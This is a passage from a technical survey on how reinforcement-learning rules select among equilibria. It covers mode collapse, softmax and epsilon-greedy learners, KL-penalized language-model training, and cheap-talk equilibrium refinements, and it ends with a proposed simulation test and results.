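The formula for the log ratio comes from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). Mode collapse means that a learner concentrates on one of several good solutions. The paper describes the ratio's growth as exponential and the collapse as inevitable even when rewards are equal. Both claims are too strong. In the example above, the ratio grows only with the square root of time. If every action has the same reward, that reward equals the average, and the formula gives a rate of zero.

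Their remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. For two tied actions, the log ratio then changes at the rate

−(p(a) − p(b)) × (sum of all rewards)

which is −0.6 at the start of the example. The gap closes, and the probabilities end at 1/2, 1/2 and 0. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good peaks, ordinary training settled on one peak, and the corrected version found all four. Its distance from the target distribution was 0.003, against 0.028 for ordinary training.

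The correction gives tied actions equal probability by making each action's probability proportional to its reward. An action with a reward of 1 is therefore still chosen a third of the time when the only other action has a reward of 2. That suits a chemist who wants many candidate molecules, but a sender that regularly uses worse messages is not at an equilibrium.

Some methods favour varied policies without any correction. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) reports this bias for actor-critic, which learns a policy together with a separate estimate of values.

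### Following the higher estimate

Epsilon-greedy learning updates Q-values the same way as the softmax learner but uses a simpler policy: it takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. It splits evenly between two top actions only if their Q-values are exactly equal, which rarely happens with noisy payoffs. With two actions, Q-values of 0.501 and 0.500, and ε = 0.1, it takes the first with probability 0.95, whereas a softmax policy at a temperature of 0.01 would take it with probability 0.525.

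Such a learner can still mix over time by switching back and forth. Suppose a poacher works two woods, and a warden always guards the one the poacher currently prefers. The guarded wood pays 0, and the unguarded one pays 3 if it is the first wood and 1 if it is the second. Whichever wood the poacher prefers soon looks worse than the other, so the two Q-values stay close together. With ε = 0.1 and small learning steps, both settle near 0.09, and the poacher prefers the first wood 64% of the time. The poacher therefore uses the woods unequally even though their Q-values are about equal, in proportions that depend on the payoffs and the exploration rate.

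The learner's average motion jumps where the two Q-values cross. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) treats equilibria on such boundaries as Filippov solutions, in which the motion on the boundary is a weighted average of the motions on either side. In the poacher's case, the weights are 64% and 36%.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* finds the same kind of switching between two epsilon-greedy players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can invest two dollars in a shared pool, which grows and is then split equally. Keeping the money always earns a player more, but when the pool grows fast enough, the players alternate between long spells of investing and short spells of keeping. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to study how the players' exploration rates affect the time they spend in each phase.

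This kind of switching requires the preferred action to become worse. In Example D the preferred message becomes better, so an epsilon-greedy sender moves away from the tie, as a softmax sender does. Calvano and colleagues report that epsilon-greedy versions of their simulations gave qualitatively similar results. This is consistent with the third check, because when interests are aligned, the only ties in the surviving patterns are the harmless ones among the middle state's spare messages.

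### When later options count

Entropy measures how evenly a player spreads its choices. An even split over n actions has entropy ln n, and a choice made with certainty has entropy 0. Entropy-regularized, or "soft", Q-learning adds a bonus of temperature × entropy to the learner's reward in every round. The choice rule is still softmax, but the Q-values now include the bonuses from later rounds.

Suppose one action leads to a situation with three equally good continuations, and another leads to a situation with a single continuation that is just as good. Wang and Wu (2026) give the recursion for comparing the two actions in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*. The three continuations add temperature × ln 3 to the value of the first situation. Softmax divides this by the temperature, so without discounting the first action is three times as likely as the second.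 With a discount factor of 0.9, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 (3^0.9). The temperature cancels in both cases, so the odds stay the same as it falls to zero.

Calvano and colleagues' remark about actions with the same continuation payoff therefore does not hold for every softmax learner. It holds for theirs because their update uses the highest Q-value at the next step and adds no bonus for variety. The bonus would make no difference in their game anyway, since today's message doesn't change tomorrow's options.

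Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, identify which optimal policy the learner approaches as the entropy weight goes to zero. They measure variety by how close a policy stays to a reference policy, which can be a uniform choice. In any finite problem, the limit is the optimal policy that departs least from the reference on average, weighting each state by how often the learner visits it. The learner may therefore give up variety in one state to get more of it later.

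Jhaveri and colleagues give an example with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. In the first state both actions are optimal, yet soft Q-learning comes to choose one of them, which they describe as a complete collapse. Strictly, the other action must keep some probability. With two actions, the later entropy bonuses can differ by at most ln 2 per round. After discounting, these differences add up to at most 9 ln 2, so the odds between the actions can't exceed 2⁹, or 512 to 1.

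Using two temperatures restores the even split. The learner estimates Q-values at a low temperature and chooses actions at a higher one, and the ratio of low to high goes to zero as both fall. If it estimates at 0.0001 and chooses at 0.01, the three continuations change the odds only to 1.01 to 1. In the limit, the learner follows the reference policy restricted to optimal actions, which is an even split when the reference is uniform.

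### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Developers often train language models with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) analyses this objective, whose best policy is

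probability of a ∝ reference probability of a × exp(reward of a / β)

If two answers earn equal rewards, the learning rule multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model starts with probability 0.45 on one correct answer, 0.05 on another and 0.5 on a wrong one. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, the wrong answer falls to about 0.00005, and the correct ones rise to about 0.9 and 0.1, keeping the odds between them at 9 to 1.

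Under this rule, the penalty does restore a ratio between equally good messages after a shock, but that ratio comes from the reference policy. In Example D, suppose the reference policy matches the equilibrium in every state. The sender can then stay at the equilibrium for any β, and it returns there after a small disturbance if β is above 0.065. Below that, the growing payoff gap outweighs the penalty, and the sender moves away. A designer could hold a knife-edge equilibrium in place, but only by supplying its probabilities in advance and penalizing departures heavily.

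In practice, training often reduces variety even though the best policy would preserve it. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out this conflict for models that earn 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula describes the policy that maximises the objective, but a real run may not reach it because the run makes a limited number of updates from sampled answers, and the policy-gradient part of each update favours answers that are already common.

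*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps declining without the penalty. With the penalty, the model keeps some of its original diversity but fits the training problems less accurately. An entropy bonus is not a reliable substitute. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites a result by Eysenbach and Levine that the bonus fails once the policy assigns high probability to an inferior solution.

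The cost of the penalty depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small language model with β between 0.001 and 0.3 and compared the results with replay, which rehearses correct solutions that the model found earlier. These are the results at β = 0.3, where accuracy is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts:

| Task and method | Diversity score | Accuracy |
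|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan the untrained model already had a diversity score of 0.91, so the penalty for moving away from that model preserved variety without reducing accuracy. On MathIR the same penalty prevented most of the learning.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the best policy under the penalty gives every action a positive probability, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. This guarantee is weak because the wrong answer in the example above also keeps a positive probability.

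### Selection by experimentation

Some learners pick out equilibria by how satisfied the players are. In Yang and Wu (2025), *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a softmax response to it for a long stretch of rounds. The player then sometimes tests the belief against what the others did. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player may still draw a new one, with probability

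ξ to the power f(expected payoff)

where ξ is a small number and f is an increasing function. Dissatisfied players therefore experiment more.

Suppose ξ is 0.01, f leaves payoffs unchanged, and a game has two equilibria. One gives both players a payoff of 2, and the other gives them 5 and 1. In the first, each player experiments with probability 0.0001 after a passed test. In the second, the player who gets 1 experiments with probability 0.01, so this equilibrium breaks down far more often, although its total payoff is higher. Yang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, play concentrates on approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest f(payoff) among the players. If the players have different functions, the selection can favour the player who is hardest to satisfy.

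Given a belief, these players still choose equally good messages with equal probability, as softmax does. But the test tolerates small errors, and a slightly wrong belief can create the small payoff difference required for unequal probabilities. The belief also stays fixed until the player replaces it, so a small disturbance doesn't build up as it does in Example D. D would still be a poor candidate, because both players lose more there than at the neighbouring equilibria without ties.

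Wang and Wu extend the result to games where the situation changes over time and players see only noisy signals of each other's actions. They apply it to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce. If firms are patient, remember enough of the past and observe each other accurately enough, suitable learning parameters lead to equilibria where even the least profitable firm earns more than under ordinary competition. Longer memory never lowers the minimum value in the selected equilibria. The firms collude because a firm with low profits experiments, so outcomes last longer when every firm's profits are high.

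### The rules side by side

The last column shows each rule's final probabilities when the payoffs are 1, 1 and 0 and the starting probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It leaves out the small probabilities that come from exploration or a positive temperature, except for epsilon-greedy learning.

| Rule | Treatment of two equally paid actions | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over Q-values | Makes them equal | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
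| Multiplicative weights, replicator dynamics | Keeps the starting ratio | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Exp3 | Keeps the log ratio on average, but it wanders | No fixed ratio |
| Roth–Erev urn | Settles at a random ratio | 2/3, 1/3, 0 on average |
| Policy gradient | Widens any gap while a worse action remains | 1, 0, 0, very slowly |
| Policy gradient with rewards divided by probability | Makes them equal | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
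| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Follows the higher estimate | 0.93 for one of the first two, with switches |
| Soft Q-learning | Favours the action with more good options later | 1/2, 1/2, 0 if no choices follow |
| Penalty for leaving a reference policy | Keeps the reference ratio | 2/3, 1/3, 0 if the start is the reference |
| Hypothesis testing | Makes them equal if beliefs are exact | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

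## Comparing the checks with equilibrium refinements

Game theorists use refinements, which are further conditions, to select among the equilibria of a game. Most refinements test an equilibrium against a small change: players occasionally make mistakes, their payoffs shift slightly, or a player works out what an unexpected move must mean. These tests do not cover how play reached the equilibrium, whereas learnability depends on whether a learning process reaches it and stays there.

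A strict equilibrium survives small mistakes and small payoff shocks because every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by a fixed amount. Examples A to D all contain ties, so the tests can give different results for them.

### Small mistakes

Trembling-hand perfection is the standard refinement based on mistakes. Suppose every player takes each available action with at least some small probability, whatever they intend. An equilibrium is perfect if, for some pattern of mistakes whose probabilities shrink to zero, the games with mistakes have equilibria that converge to it. One such pattern is enough, even if it is implausible.

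In Example A, the sender uses L in states 0, 1 and 2 and H in state 3, and state 2 is tied. Let e₀, e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the probabilities of sending the wrong message in each state. If they are small, L remains at least as good as H in state 2 when

e₃ ≥ 4e₀ + 3e₁ + 2e₂

A mistake in state 3 raises the reply to L towards 2, which makes L more attractive to the sender in state 2, while mistakes in the other states make H more attractive by lowering the reply to H towards 2. If the sender errs equally often in all states, the condition fails. But if the sender errs with probability 0.01 in state 3 and 0.001 elsewhere, the reply to L is 1.0067 and the reply to H is 2.9940. The reply to L is slightly closer to 2, so the sender still prefers L in state 2. A is therefore perfect, although a softmax learner cannot rest there.

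The condition requires at least three times as many mistakes in state 3 as in state 1, but the learner makes mistakes equally often in both. Uniform exploration is equally common in every state. Softmax makes a mistake less often the more payoff it loses, and the wrong message loses 4 in both states.

The other examples are perfect too, and they don't need a special pattern of mistakes. In Example B the receiver replies 2 to both messages. If mistakes are more common in some states, the sender can deliberately use the wrong message in the others until both replies are 2 again, without lowering its payoff. In Example C the sender already uses both messages in both states more often than any small mistake requires. In Example D the sender can offset mistakes in other states by slightly changing its message probabilities in the middle state.

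Perfection generally rules out little in cheap-talk games. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two equally likely states, two messages and two actions. Both players earn 2 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. In one equilibrium, the sender flips a coin between a code and its reverse, and the receiver flips a coin between the two ways of reading it. Both earn 1 on average, half the maximum. This equilibrium is perfect, and it also satisfies strategic stability, a much more demanding refinement that considers all small mistakes at once.

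A learnable equilibrium isn't always perfect either, at least in games outside cheap talk. Suppose Column earns 1 from Left and 0 from Right, whatever Row does, while Row earns 0 at (Bottom, Right) and 1 otherwise. Bottom is never better than Top and sometimes worse, so Row always plays Top in the only perfect equilibrium. But if both players are softmax learners at a temperature of 0.1, Column plays Right only about once in 22,000 rounds. Top's advantage is then just 0.000045, so Row plays Bottom almost exactly half the time. Uniform exploration can make Row favor Top again. If Column explores with ε = 0.01, Top's advantage is about 0.005, and at a temperature of 0.001 Row plays Top with odds of roughly 150 to 1. This works only when the temperature is small compared with ε.

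### Small payoff shocks

Harsanyi proposed a different test, which also offers an explanation of why people seem to randomize. Each player receives a small private payoff shock before acting. Almost every player then has a strictly best action, but the other players can't see the shock, so that player's choice looks random to them. An equilibrium is purifiable if, as the shocks shrink, the game with shocks has equilibria whose average behaviour approaches it.

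In the ticket inspector game, suppose the effort of a check is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 euros each day. An inspector who checks one time in ten checks only on days when the effort is below 0.92 euros. A check must therefore bring in 0.92 euros on average, so the passenger must ride without a ticket with probability 0.184 instead of 0.2. With smaller shocks, this probability is closer to 0.2.

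For cheap talk, the simplest shock is a private bonus or penalty attached to each message, with the same distribution in every state. As explained under the second check, independent bonuses from the extreme-value distribution produce the softmax rule, and their scale is the temperature. A logit limit, an equilibrium that logit equilibria approach as the temperature falls to zero, is therefore an equilibrium that can be purified with this particular shock.

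A fails whenever the shocks are symmetric. To send L nearly always in state 2, the sender must usually prefer it. But any use of H in state 2 makes H the better message, so with symmetric shocks the sender would choose H at least half the time. A would survive if the shocks always favoured L, just as it survived well-chosen mistakes.

In B, the payoff gap is linear in the state, so the shocks cannot make senders favour one message at both ends of the range and the other in the middle. In C, the gap is the same in both states, so equal shocks lead to equal probabilities.

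D passes the check that adds small private payoff shocks. If the private advantage of L over H in the middle state is uniformly distributed between −0.01 and 0.01, the equilibrium probability of L is 0.735 instead of 0.720, and L's payoff before the shock is 0.0047 higher than H's. As the shocks shrink, the probability returns to 0.720.

| Example | Trembling-hand perfection | Purification | Logit limit | Stability |
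|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a tied border state must always send L | Passes if state 3 errs often enough | Fails under symmetric shocks, because using H makes H better | Fails for the same reason | No rest point nearby |
| B: a pool with a hole | Passes, because the sender can balance the replies | Fails if messages have the same shocks in every state | Fails, because the odds cannot favour one message only at both ends | No rest point nearby |
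| C: payoffs ignore the state | Passes, because both messages are in use in both states | Fails if the shocks don't depend on the state | Fails, because both states have the same odds | No rest point nearby |
| D: the middle state mixes unequally | Passes, because the middle state can offset mistakes | Passes, because sending L more often creates the payoff gap | Passes for the same reason | Fails, because the payoff gap outgrows the disturbance |

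The entry for B depends on which of the sender's preferences the shocks change. If they change how much the sender likes each reply, B survives, because both messages get the same reply and every sender remains indifferent between them. The shocks eliminate B only if they give senders a preference between the messages themselves.

D shows that a robust equilibrium may not be learnable. Nearby games have nearby equilibria, but a softmax learner moves away from all of them. Purification establishes that each perturbed game has an equilibrium, but not that play returns to it.

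### Senders who don't care about the state

In C, the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, so all equilibrium messages must give the sender the same payoff, as the first check showed. *Robust Communication* (2025) credits Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) with an early robustness result for such games. They took Chakraborty and Harbaugh's multidimensional model and made the receiver slightly uncertain about the sender's preferences.

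They assume that the shocks make the sender's utility function vary over a continuous range, so no single function has positive probability. This function does not depend on the state, and the sender knows it while the receiver knows only its distribution. For any two actions, at most one of the possible functions makes the sender indifferent between them. Under these assumptions, no equilibrium with finitely many messages influences the receiver.

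In an influential equilibrium, some senders must use different messages in different states. A sender who doesn't care about the state will do this only if the two resulting actions are equally good for them. At most one utility function makes any given pair of actions equally good, and that function has probability zero, so with probability one a sender uses the same message in every state.

In C, for example, suppose the client's current position is a private number r, spread evenly between 0.39 and 0.41, instead of being fixed at 0.4. A sender with r = 0.395 prefers the reply 0.7 to the reply 0.1 in both states, and one with r = 0.405 prefers 0.1 in both. Half the senders always say H and half always say L. The messages now carry information about r, which the receiver doesn't care about, and the receiver replies to each with 0.5.

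The result changes little if the number of possible utility functions is large but finite. With two messages and 100 equally likely functions, at least 98% of senders ignore the state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed that influence can survive if one function is likely enough, because senders with that function can still be indifferent between messages.

Diehl and Kuzmics's result and the softmax result for the same games both concern indifference, whether or not anyone mixes. In Diehl and Kuzmics's model, a sender's taste stays fixed across states, while softmax behaves like a taste redrawn every round. In both cases, the state doesn't affect which message is better, so it doesn't affect which message the sender chooses.

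Uncertainty about the receiver is less damaging. If only the receiver's beliefs about the state are private, the sender averages over the possible reactions, and influential equilibria still exist. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) studies receivers with a little private information. In some games, this information doesn't change the most the sender can get. In others, that maximum is fragile, but less rewarding informative equilibria survive.

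A shock that depends on the state can also preserve communication. *Robust Communication* adds to the sender's payoff a small term that may vary with both the state and the sender's private circumstances. The same held for C in the first check, where a slight preference for high replies in state 1 was enough for a softmax rest point. But Levy and Razin conclude in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that when interests are far enough apart, any informative equilibrium rests on knife-edge assumptions, however many dimensions the state has.

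### Repeated games

Mixing that depends on past events raises a similar difficulty. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2008) examines equilibria in which each player remembers only the previous round and cooperates with a probability that depends on it. The players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and their probabilities vary with the previous round only to keep the opponent indifferent.

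The shocks in their model are private and independent across players and rounds. For almost every distribution of shocks, these equilibria are not limits of equilibria with one-round memory in the perturbed game. If a player faces the same payoffs after two different histories, apart from a new shock drawn from the same distribution, they have no reason to behave differently. The history here corresponds to the state in C.

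If players in the perturbed game can condition on the whole history, every equilibrium in which all actions have positive probability becomes purifiable. Tiny differences in what players expect to happen later can then support different behaviour now.

*A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) extends the negative result to games in which players move in turn. Independent shocks are again added to payoffs in each period. If all players except possibly one have finite memory, the only purifiable equilibria are Markov, meaning that behaviour depends on the past only through what still matters for payoffs.

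### When mixing stands for hidden information

A defender of knife-edge equilibria could reply that no real adviser flips a weighted coin. The probabilities in the model may stand for information that the model leaves out, such as the adviser's mood or a taste for certain words. If the learner observes this information, it can keep a separate row of its table for each case and no longer needs to mix.

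The reply can work for D. Suppose the sender has a hidden taste worth 0.01 in the middle state, which favours L with probability 0.72 and H otherwise. A learner that sends the message it favours produces almost exactly the probabilities of D. The underlying payoffs are then nearly equal, so the taste makes one message clearly best in each row. At a temperature of 0.001, the learner follows its taste with odds of about 22,000 to 1. A small disturbance hardly changes what it sends, so it returns to its earlier behaviour. The probability of favouring L doesn't have to be exactly 0.72, because any value between about 0.69 and 0.75 keeps the payoff gap smaller than the taste.

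But the reply fails for the smooth shocks that purification normally uses. If tastes are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, some senders always barely prefer one message. A small error in the payoffs makes some of them switch, which changes the payoff gap by 16 times the original error. The learner then leaves the equilibrium, however finely it distinguishes between tastes.

So hidden information can make D learnable if it comes in distinct types, in about the right proportions, with tastes that are strong compared with the temperature. The requirement for C is stricter, because the hidden taste would have to favour H in 40% of cases in state 0 and 93% in state 1. The sender's preferences would then depend on the state after all.

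### Reasoning about unexpected messages

A third type of refinement relies on what a receiver should conclude from a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. These refinements come from signalling games, where sending a message takes money or effort, as when a worker spends years in education to impress an employer. Under the intuitive criterion, the receiver attributes an unexpected message only to senders who could gain from it. If one of them is then sure to gain, the equilibrium fails. Under D1, which is stricter, the receiver attributes the message to whichever sender would gain from the widest range of responses.

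Neither refinement rules out any equilibrium outcome in cheap talk. Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, repeats an argument by Farrell that any outcome has a version in which the sender uses every message with positive probability. For example, a sender who babbles can randomize over all the messages. No message is then unexpected, so a rule about unexpected messages never applies. When education is costly, the sender can't do this, because sending an extra message would lower its payoff.

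A softmax learner produces this noisy version by itself, and its exploration rule settles what a rare message means.

Theorists have therefore proposed other conditions for cheap talk. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) introduced "no incentive to separate", or NITS, which requires that a sender in the lowest state not want to prove what the state is. In the uniform Crawford–Sobel game with a bias of 0.1, this sender wants a reply of 0.1. Proving the state would bring a reply of 0, which misses by 0.1. Babbling brings 0.5, which misses by 0.4, so babbling fails NITS. The equilibrium with two segments brings 0.15, which misses by only 0.05, so it passes. Under a regularity condition that this game satisfies, only the equilibrium with the most segments passes.

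NITS can rule out a pattern that softmax learners reach, even when the sender and receiver have the same interests. With five states and no bias, a learner can end at a pattern that pools states 0 and 0.25. The receiver replies to the pooled message with 0.125, so a sender in state 0 would rather prove the state and get a reply of 0. The pattern therefore fails NITS, but the learner can still end there because it has no message that would prove the state.

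Gordon and colleagues make the same selection as NITS through best responses. They put the messages in a fixed order and allow only monotonic strategies, in which higher states send higher messages and higher messages get higher replies. In their coin-flipping example, this removes the reverse code. The remaining code never does worse than sending the same message in both states, and it does better when the receiver reads it correctly. Weak dominance, which discards any strategy that never does better than another and sometimes does worse, therefore selects full communication.

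For the Crawford–Sobel game, they prove that alternating best responses lead from any starting point to the equilibrium with the most segments, under the same regularity condition and with enough messages. Suppose the bias is 0.05, there are three messages, and everyone starts by sending the middle one. Because of the order, the receiver attributes the low message to state 0 and the high message to state 1, so the replies are 0, 0.5 and 1. Senders below 0.2 now prefer the low message, and those above 0.7 prefer the high one. The next replies are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.85, which move the borders to 0.225 and 0.6. The borders eventually settle at 0.133 and 0.467, and the replies at 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

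This is also a learning process, but its prediction is nearly the opposite of the one for a softmax learner with a substantial bias. Unused messages explain much of the difference. Under monotonic strategies, an unused message ends up meaning "the lowest state", and no sender wants to use it. Under uniform exploration, the receiver answers an unused message with 0.5, which is what a sender in state 0.45 wants. The closest of the three equilibrium replies is 0.2 away from that. A softmax learner with an unused message would therefore leave the equilibrium that best responses select.

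Gordon and colleagues also discuss work by Dilmé, who asks which equilibria have a close counterpart in *every* game with nearly the same payoffs. With an upward bias and the regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most segments does. Dilmé's requirement is much stricter than purification, which requires a nearby equilibrium only for the chosen type of shock.

Theorists often justify the intuitive criterion by imagining a speech in which the sender explains why an unexpected move should be believed. Clark and Fudenberg (2021) add cheap talk to a signalling game so that the sender can actually make this speech, and they call their refinement justified communication equilibrium. It applies to games with costly signals as well as talk, so it doesn't directly address pure cheap talk.

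Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, compares whole equilibria. One equilibrium is more persuasive than another if it contains a message that all of its senders would eventually choose to send. Some of these senders may prefer the other equilibrium at first, but they change their minds once the receiver knows that the rest have left it.

Two of Farrell's games illustrate the criterion. Each has two sender types and two equilibria, full revelation and babbling. In the first game, a sender gets 3 if the receiver identifies the type, 2 if the receiver learns nothing and 0 if the receiver is wrong. Both types prefer revelation, so revelation is more persuasive. In the second, correct identification gives the sender only 1, so babbling is more persuasive.

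Softmax learning wouldn't select between the equilibria in either game. The receiver has only three possible actions and changes action only when confident enough of the type. Near babbling, a small disturbance leaves the action unchanged, so every message still yields a payoff of 2 and the learner returns to an even split. Near full revelation with two messages, lying yields a payoff of 0, so the learner stays there too, even in the second game, where both types would be better off babbling. Babbling is unstable in the model of Calvano and colleagues because the receiver there adjusts the reply to every small change in the messages.

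Persuasiveness does not select the most informative equilibrium in the Crawford–Sobel game. NITS does, but it requires a lowest state, which many games lack. Zeng leaves open whether one criterion can select a unique outcome in both the Crawford–Sobel game and the standard education game.

### Learnability as a refinement

Evolutionary game theory has long used dynamics to select equilibria. In a large population that interacts in pairs, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more against any slightly different population than that population earns against itself. Calvano and colleagues cite two results on languages of this kind. Wärneryd (1993) showed that when interests coincide and players use pure strategies, only fully informative equilibria satisfy a weak version of evolutionary stability. Pawlowitsch (2008) showed that with mixed strategies, the replicator dynamics can get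 stuck at inferior languages. The second result is closer to the third check's result for softmax learners.

Many games have no evolutionarily stable strategy, so Hofbauer proposed a weaker condition in 2003. *A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (Du, 2026) defines it for symmetric two-player games. An equilibrium is learnable if play returns to it after small disturbances under at least one *myopic adjustment dynamic*. Such a dynamic changes the population's strategy smoothly, never in a direction that lowers the payoff against the current population, and leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged.

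Du's first example is a coordination game with two actions, a and b. Both players get 2 if they choose the same action and 1 if they don't. The game has three symmetric equilibria: everyone plays a, everyone plays b, or everyone mixes evenly. If a fraction x of the population plays a, the payoff of a exceeds that of b by 2x − 1. If x rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the payoff of a is 0.02 higher than that of b, and no myopic adjustment dynamic can reduce x. The even mix is therefore not learnable under any such dynamic.

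The index gives the same answer without any dynamics. It is a number attached to each equilibrium, and in a generic symmetric game with positive payoffs it equals

(−1)^(n − 1) × the sign of the determinant

where n is the number of actions in use and the determinant is that of the payoff matrix restricted to those actions. For everyone playing a, n is 1 and the determinant is 2, so the index is +1. For the even mix, n is 2 and the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so the index is −1. The indices of all the equilibria add up to +1, so a game with 2k + 1 equilibria has k with index −1.

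Hofbauer stated that in generic two-player games an equilibrium is learnable exactly when its index is +1, but he never published a proof. Demichelis and Ritzberger (2003) proved that a learnable equilibrium must have index +1. Du proved the converse for symmetric games in a note of June 2026. Requiring index +1 removes nearly half the equilibria of a typical game with many equilibria, whereas perfection and its stronger variants remove none in generic simultaneous-move games.

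The proof constructs a suitable dynamic. With three actions in use, two numbers describe how far the population is from equilibrium. A 2 × 2 matrix B turns these numbers into payoff differences. Du lets the population move α units in the direction of higher payoffs and β units at right angles to it. Sideways movement neither raises nor lowers the payoff, so β can be as large as necessary. If the entries in the corners of B are

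B = (a, b; c, d)

then the population returns to equilibrium when the determinant of B is positive, which index +1 guarantees, and

α(a + d) + β(b − c) < 0

Whenever b and c differ, a large enough β of the right sign meets this condition. For more actions, Du breaks the problem into blocks. Index +1 ensures that payoffs push the population away from the equilibrium in an even number of directions, so Du can pair these directions and steer the population sideways within each pair.

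The three-action version of the coordination game shows why b and c must differ. Its even mix over all three actions has index +1, but B is (2, 1; 1, 2), so b − c is zero and sideways movement has no effect on the condition. Since 4α is positive, the equilibrium isn't learnable. If the payoff from playing a against b rises from 1 to 1.02, a nearby mix becomes learnable, but only under a dynamic that moves more than 200 times as far sideways as towards higher payoffs, which nobody would expect of an ordinary learning rule.

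Hofbauer's condition therefore allows different learning rules, while the four checks examine what a fixed rule does. At a positive temperature, a softmax learner doesn't follow a myopic adjustment dynamic, because its rest points are slightly away from the Nash equilibria. The two approaches are consistent in the asymmetric matching pennies game, where gradual softmax learning reaches the only equilibrium, which must have index +1 because the game is generic.

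D resembles the even mix in the two-action game. If we vary only how often the middle state uses L, D lies between two equilibria without ties, which is the pattern of an equilibrium with index −1.

The comparison can't be exact, because the index results assume generic games and cheap talk is not generic. In the coin-flipping example, "always send the high message" and "always send the low message" earn the same payoff against every strategy of the receiver. A payoff matrix with two identical rows has determinant zero, so the formula gives neither +1 nor −1. Synonyms have the same effect, because swapping them changes no payoff when the receiver treats them alike. They also turn single equilibria into connected families, in which the sender can shift probability between synonyms. Theorists can assign an index to a whole family, but that index wouldn't determine which member a learner reaches.

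## Testing the predictions in simulations and in the laboratory

The four checks predict what a learner does near an equilibrium, so a simulation can test them by starting the learner there. Calvano and colleagues started theirs from babbling and from full revelation. Neither equilibrium needs unequal probabilities on equally good messages, so the simulations test the paper's theorems but not its remark about knife-edge equilibria.

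### Starting a learner at an excluded equilibrium

Their model contains a suitable starting point for a direct test. With 21 states and a bias of 0.1, the most informative partition that is an equilibrium has pools of 1, 7 and 13 states, counting from the lowest. The receiver replies 0, 0.2 and 0.7. A sender in state 0.35, at the top of the middle pool, wants the reply 0.45, which is 0.25 away from both 0.2 and 0.7. The equilibrium requires this sender always to use the middle pool's message. (State 0 has a tie too, but exploration raises the reply to its own messages slightly, so the sender prefers them.)

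As in Example A, using the other message makes it more attractive. If the sender in state 0.35 uses the top pool's message one time in a hundred, that message already pays about 0.0002 more than the assigned one. At a temperature of 0.0001, the learner should therefore leave. A test could go as follows:

1. Set the Q-values so that softmax gives the equilibrium's probabilities. To send the assigned message 99 times in 100 at a temperature of 0.0001, the two entries must differ by 0.00046.
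2. Keep the temperature and exploration at their final values from the first round.
3. At regular intervals, record the probability of each tied message and the payoff it would currently earn.
4. Repeat with other temperatures, exploration rates and learning rates. A lower learning rate should make the learner leave more slowly, but it should still leave.
5. Repeat every setting with many random seeds, and run the same procedure at an equilibrium the learner should keep, such as full revelation without bias.

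Step 2 matters because a high initial temperature erases the starting point. Suppose a learner with 21 states starts at full revelation with correct Q-values. Sending the neighbouring state's message lowers its payoff by only 0.05², or 0.0025, so at a temperature of 0.01 it sends that message 78% as often as the true one.

Runs that start at Example A should all leave in the same direction, while runs that start at the rest point near Example D should split between its two neighbours. At a temperature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, a small disturbance near that rest point doubles about every 20 rounds, so a few hundred rounds should be enough to see the runs split. Example C is the cleanest test of equal mixing, because its sender should settle into mixing equally and stay there. In A and D, payoff differences drive the learner away from its starting point, and it may never mix equally.

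The number of seeds limits how firmly simulations can rule out that learners end at a given equilibrium. If none of 1,000 runs ends there, the probability of doing so could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

### Simulations with an exact receiver

Calvano and colleagues used 21 states, a learning rate of 0.05, exploration of 0.001 and a temperature that fell by 0.01% per round until it reached 0.0001. They ran 1,000 simulations from each starting policy, with up to 100 million rounds in each. Without bias, every run converged, with these scores for informativeness:

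| Starting policy | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| Full revelation | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

No run scored below the lower bound in their Theorem 3, and the lowest score equaled it. The learner also left the babbling equilibrium in every run, as the third check predicts.

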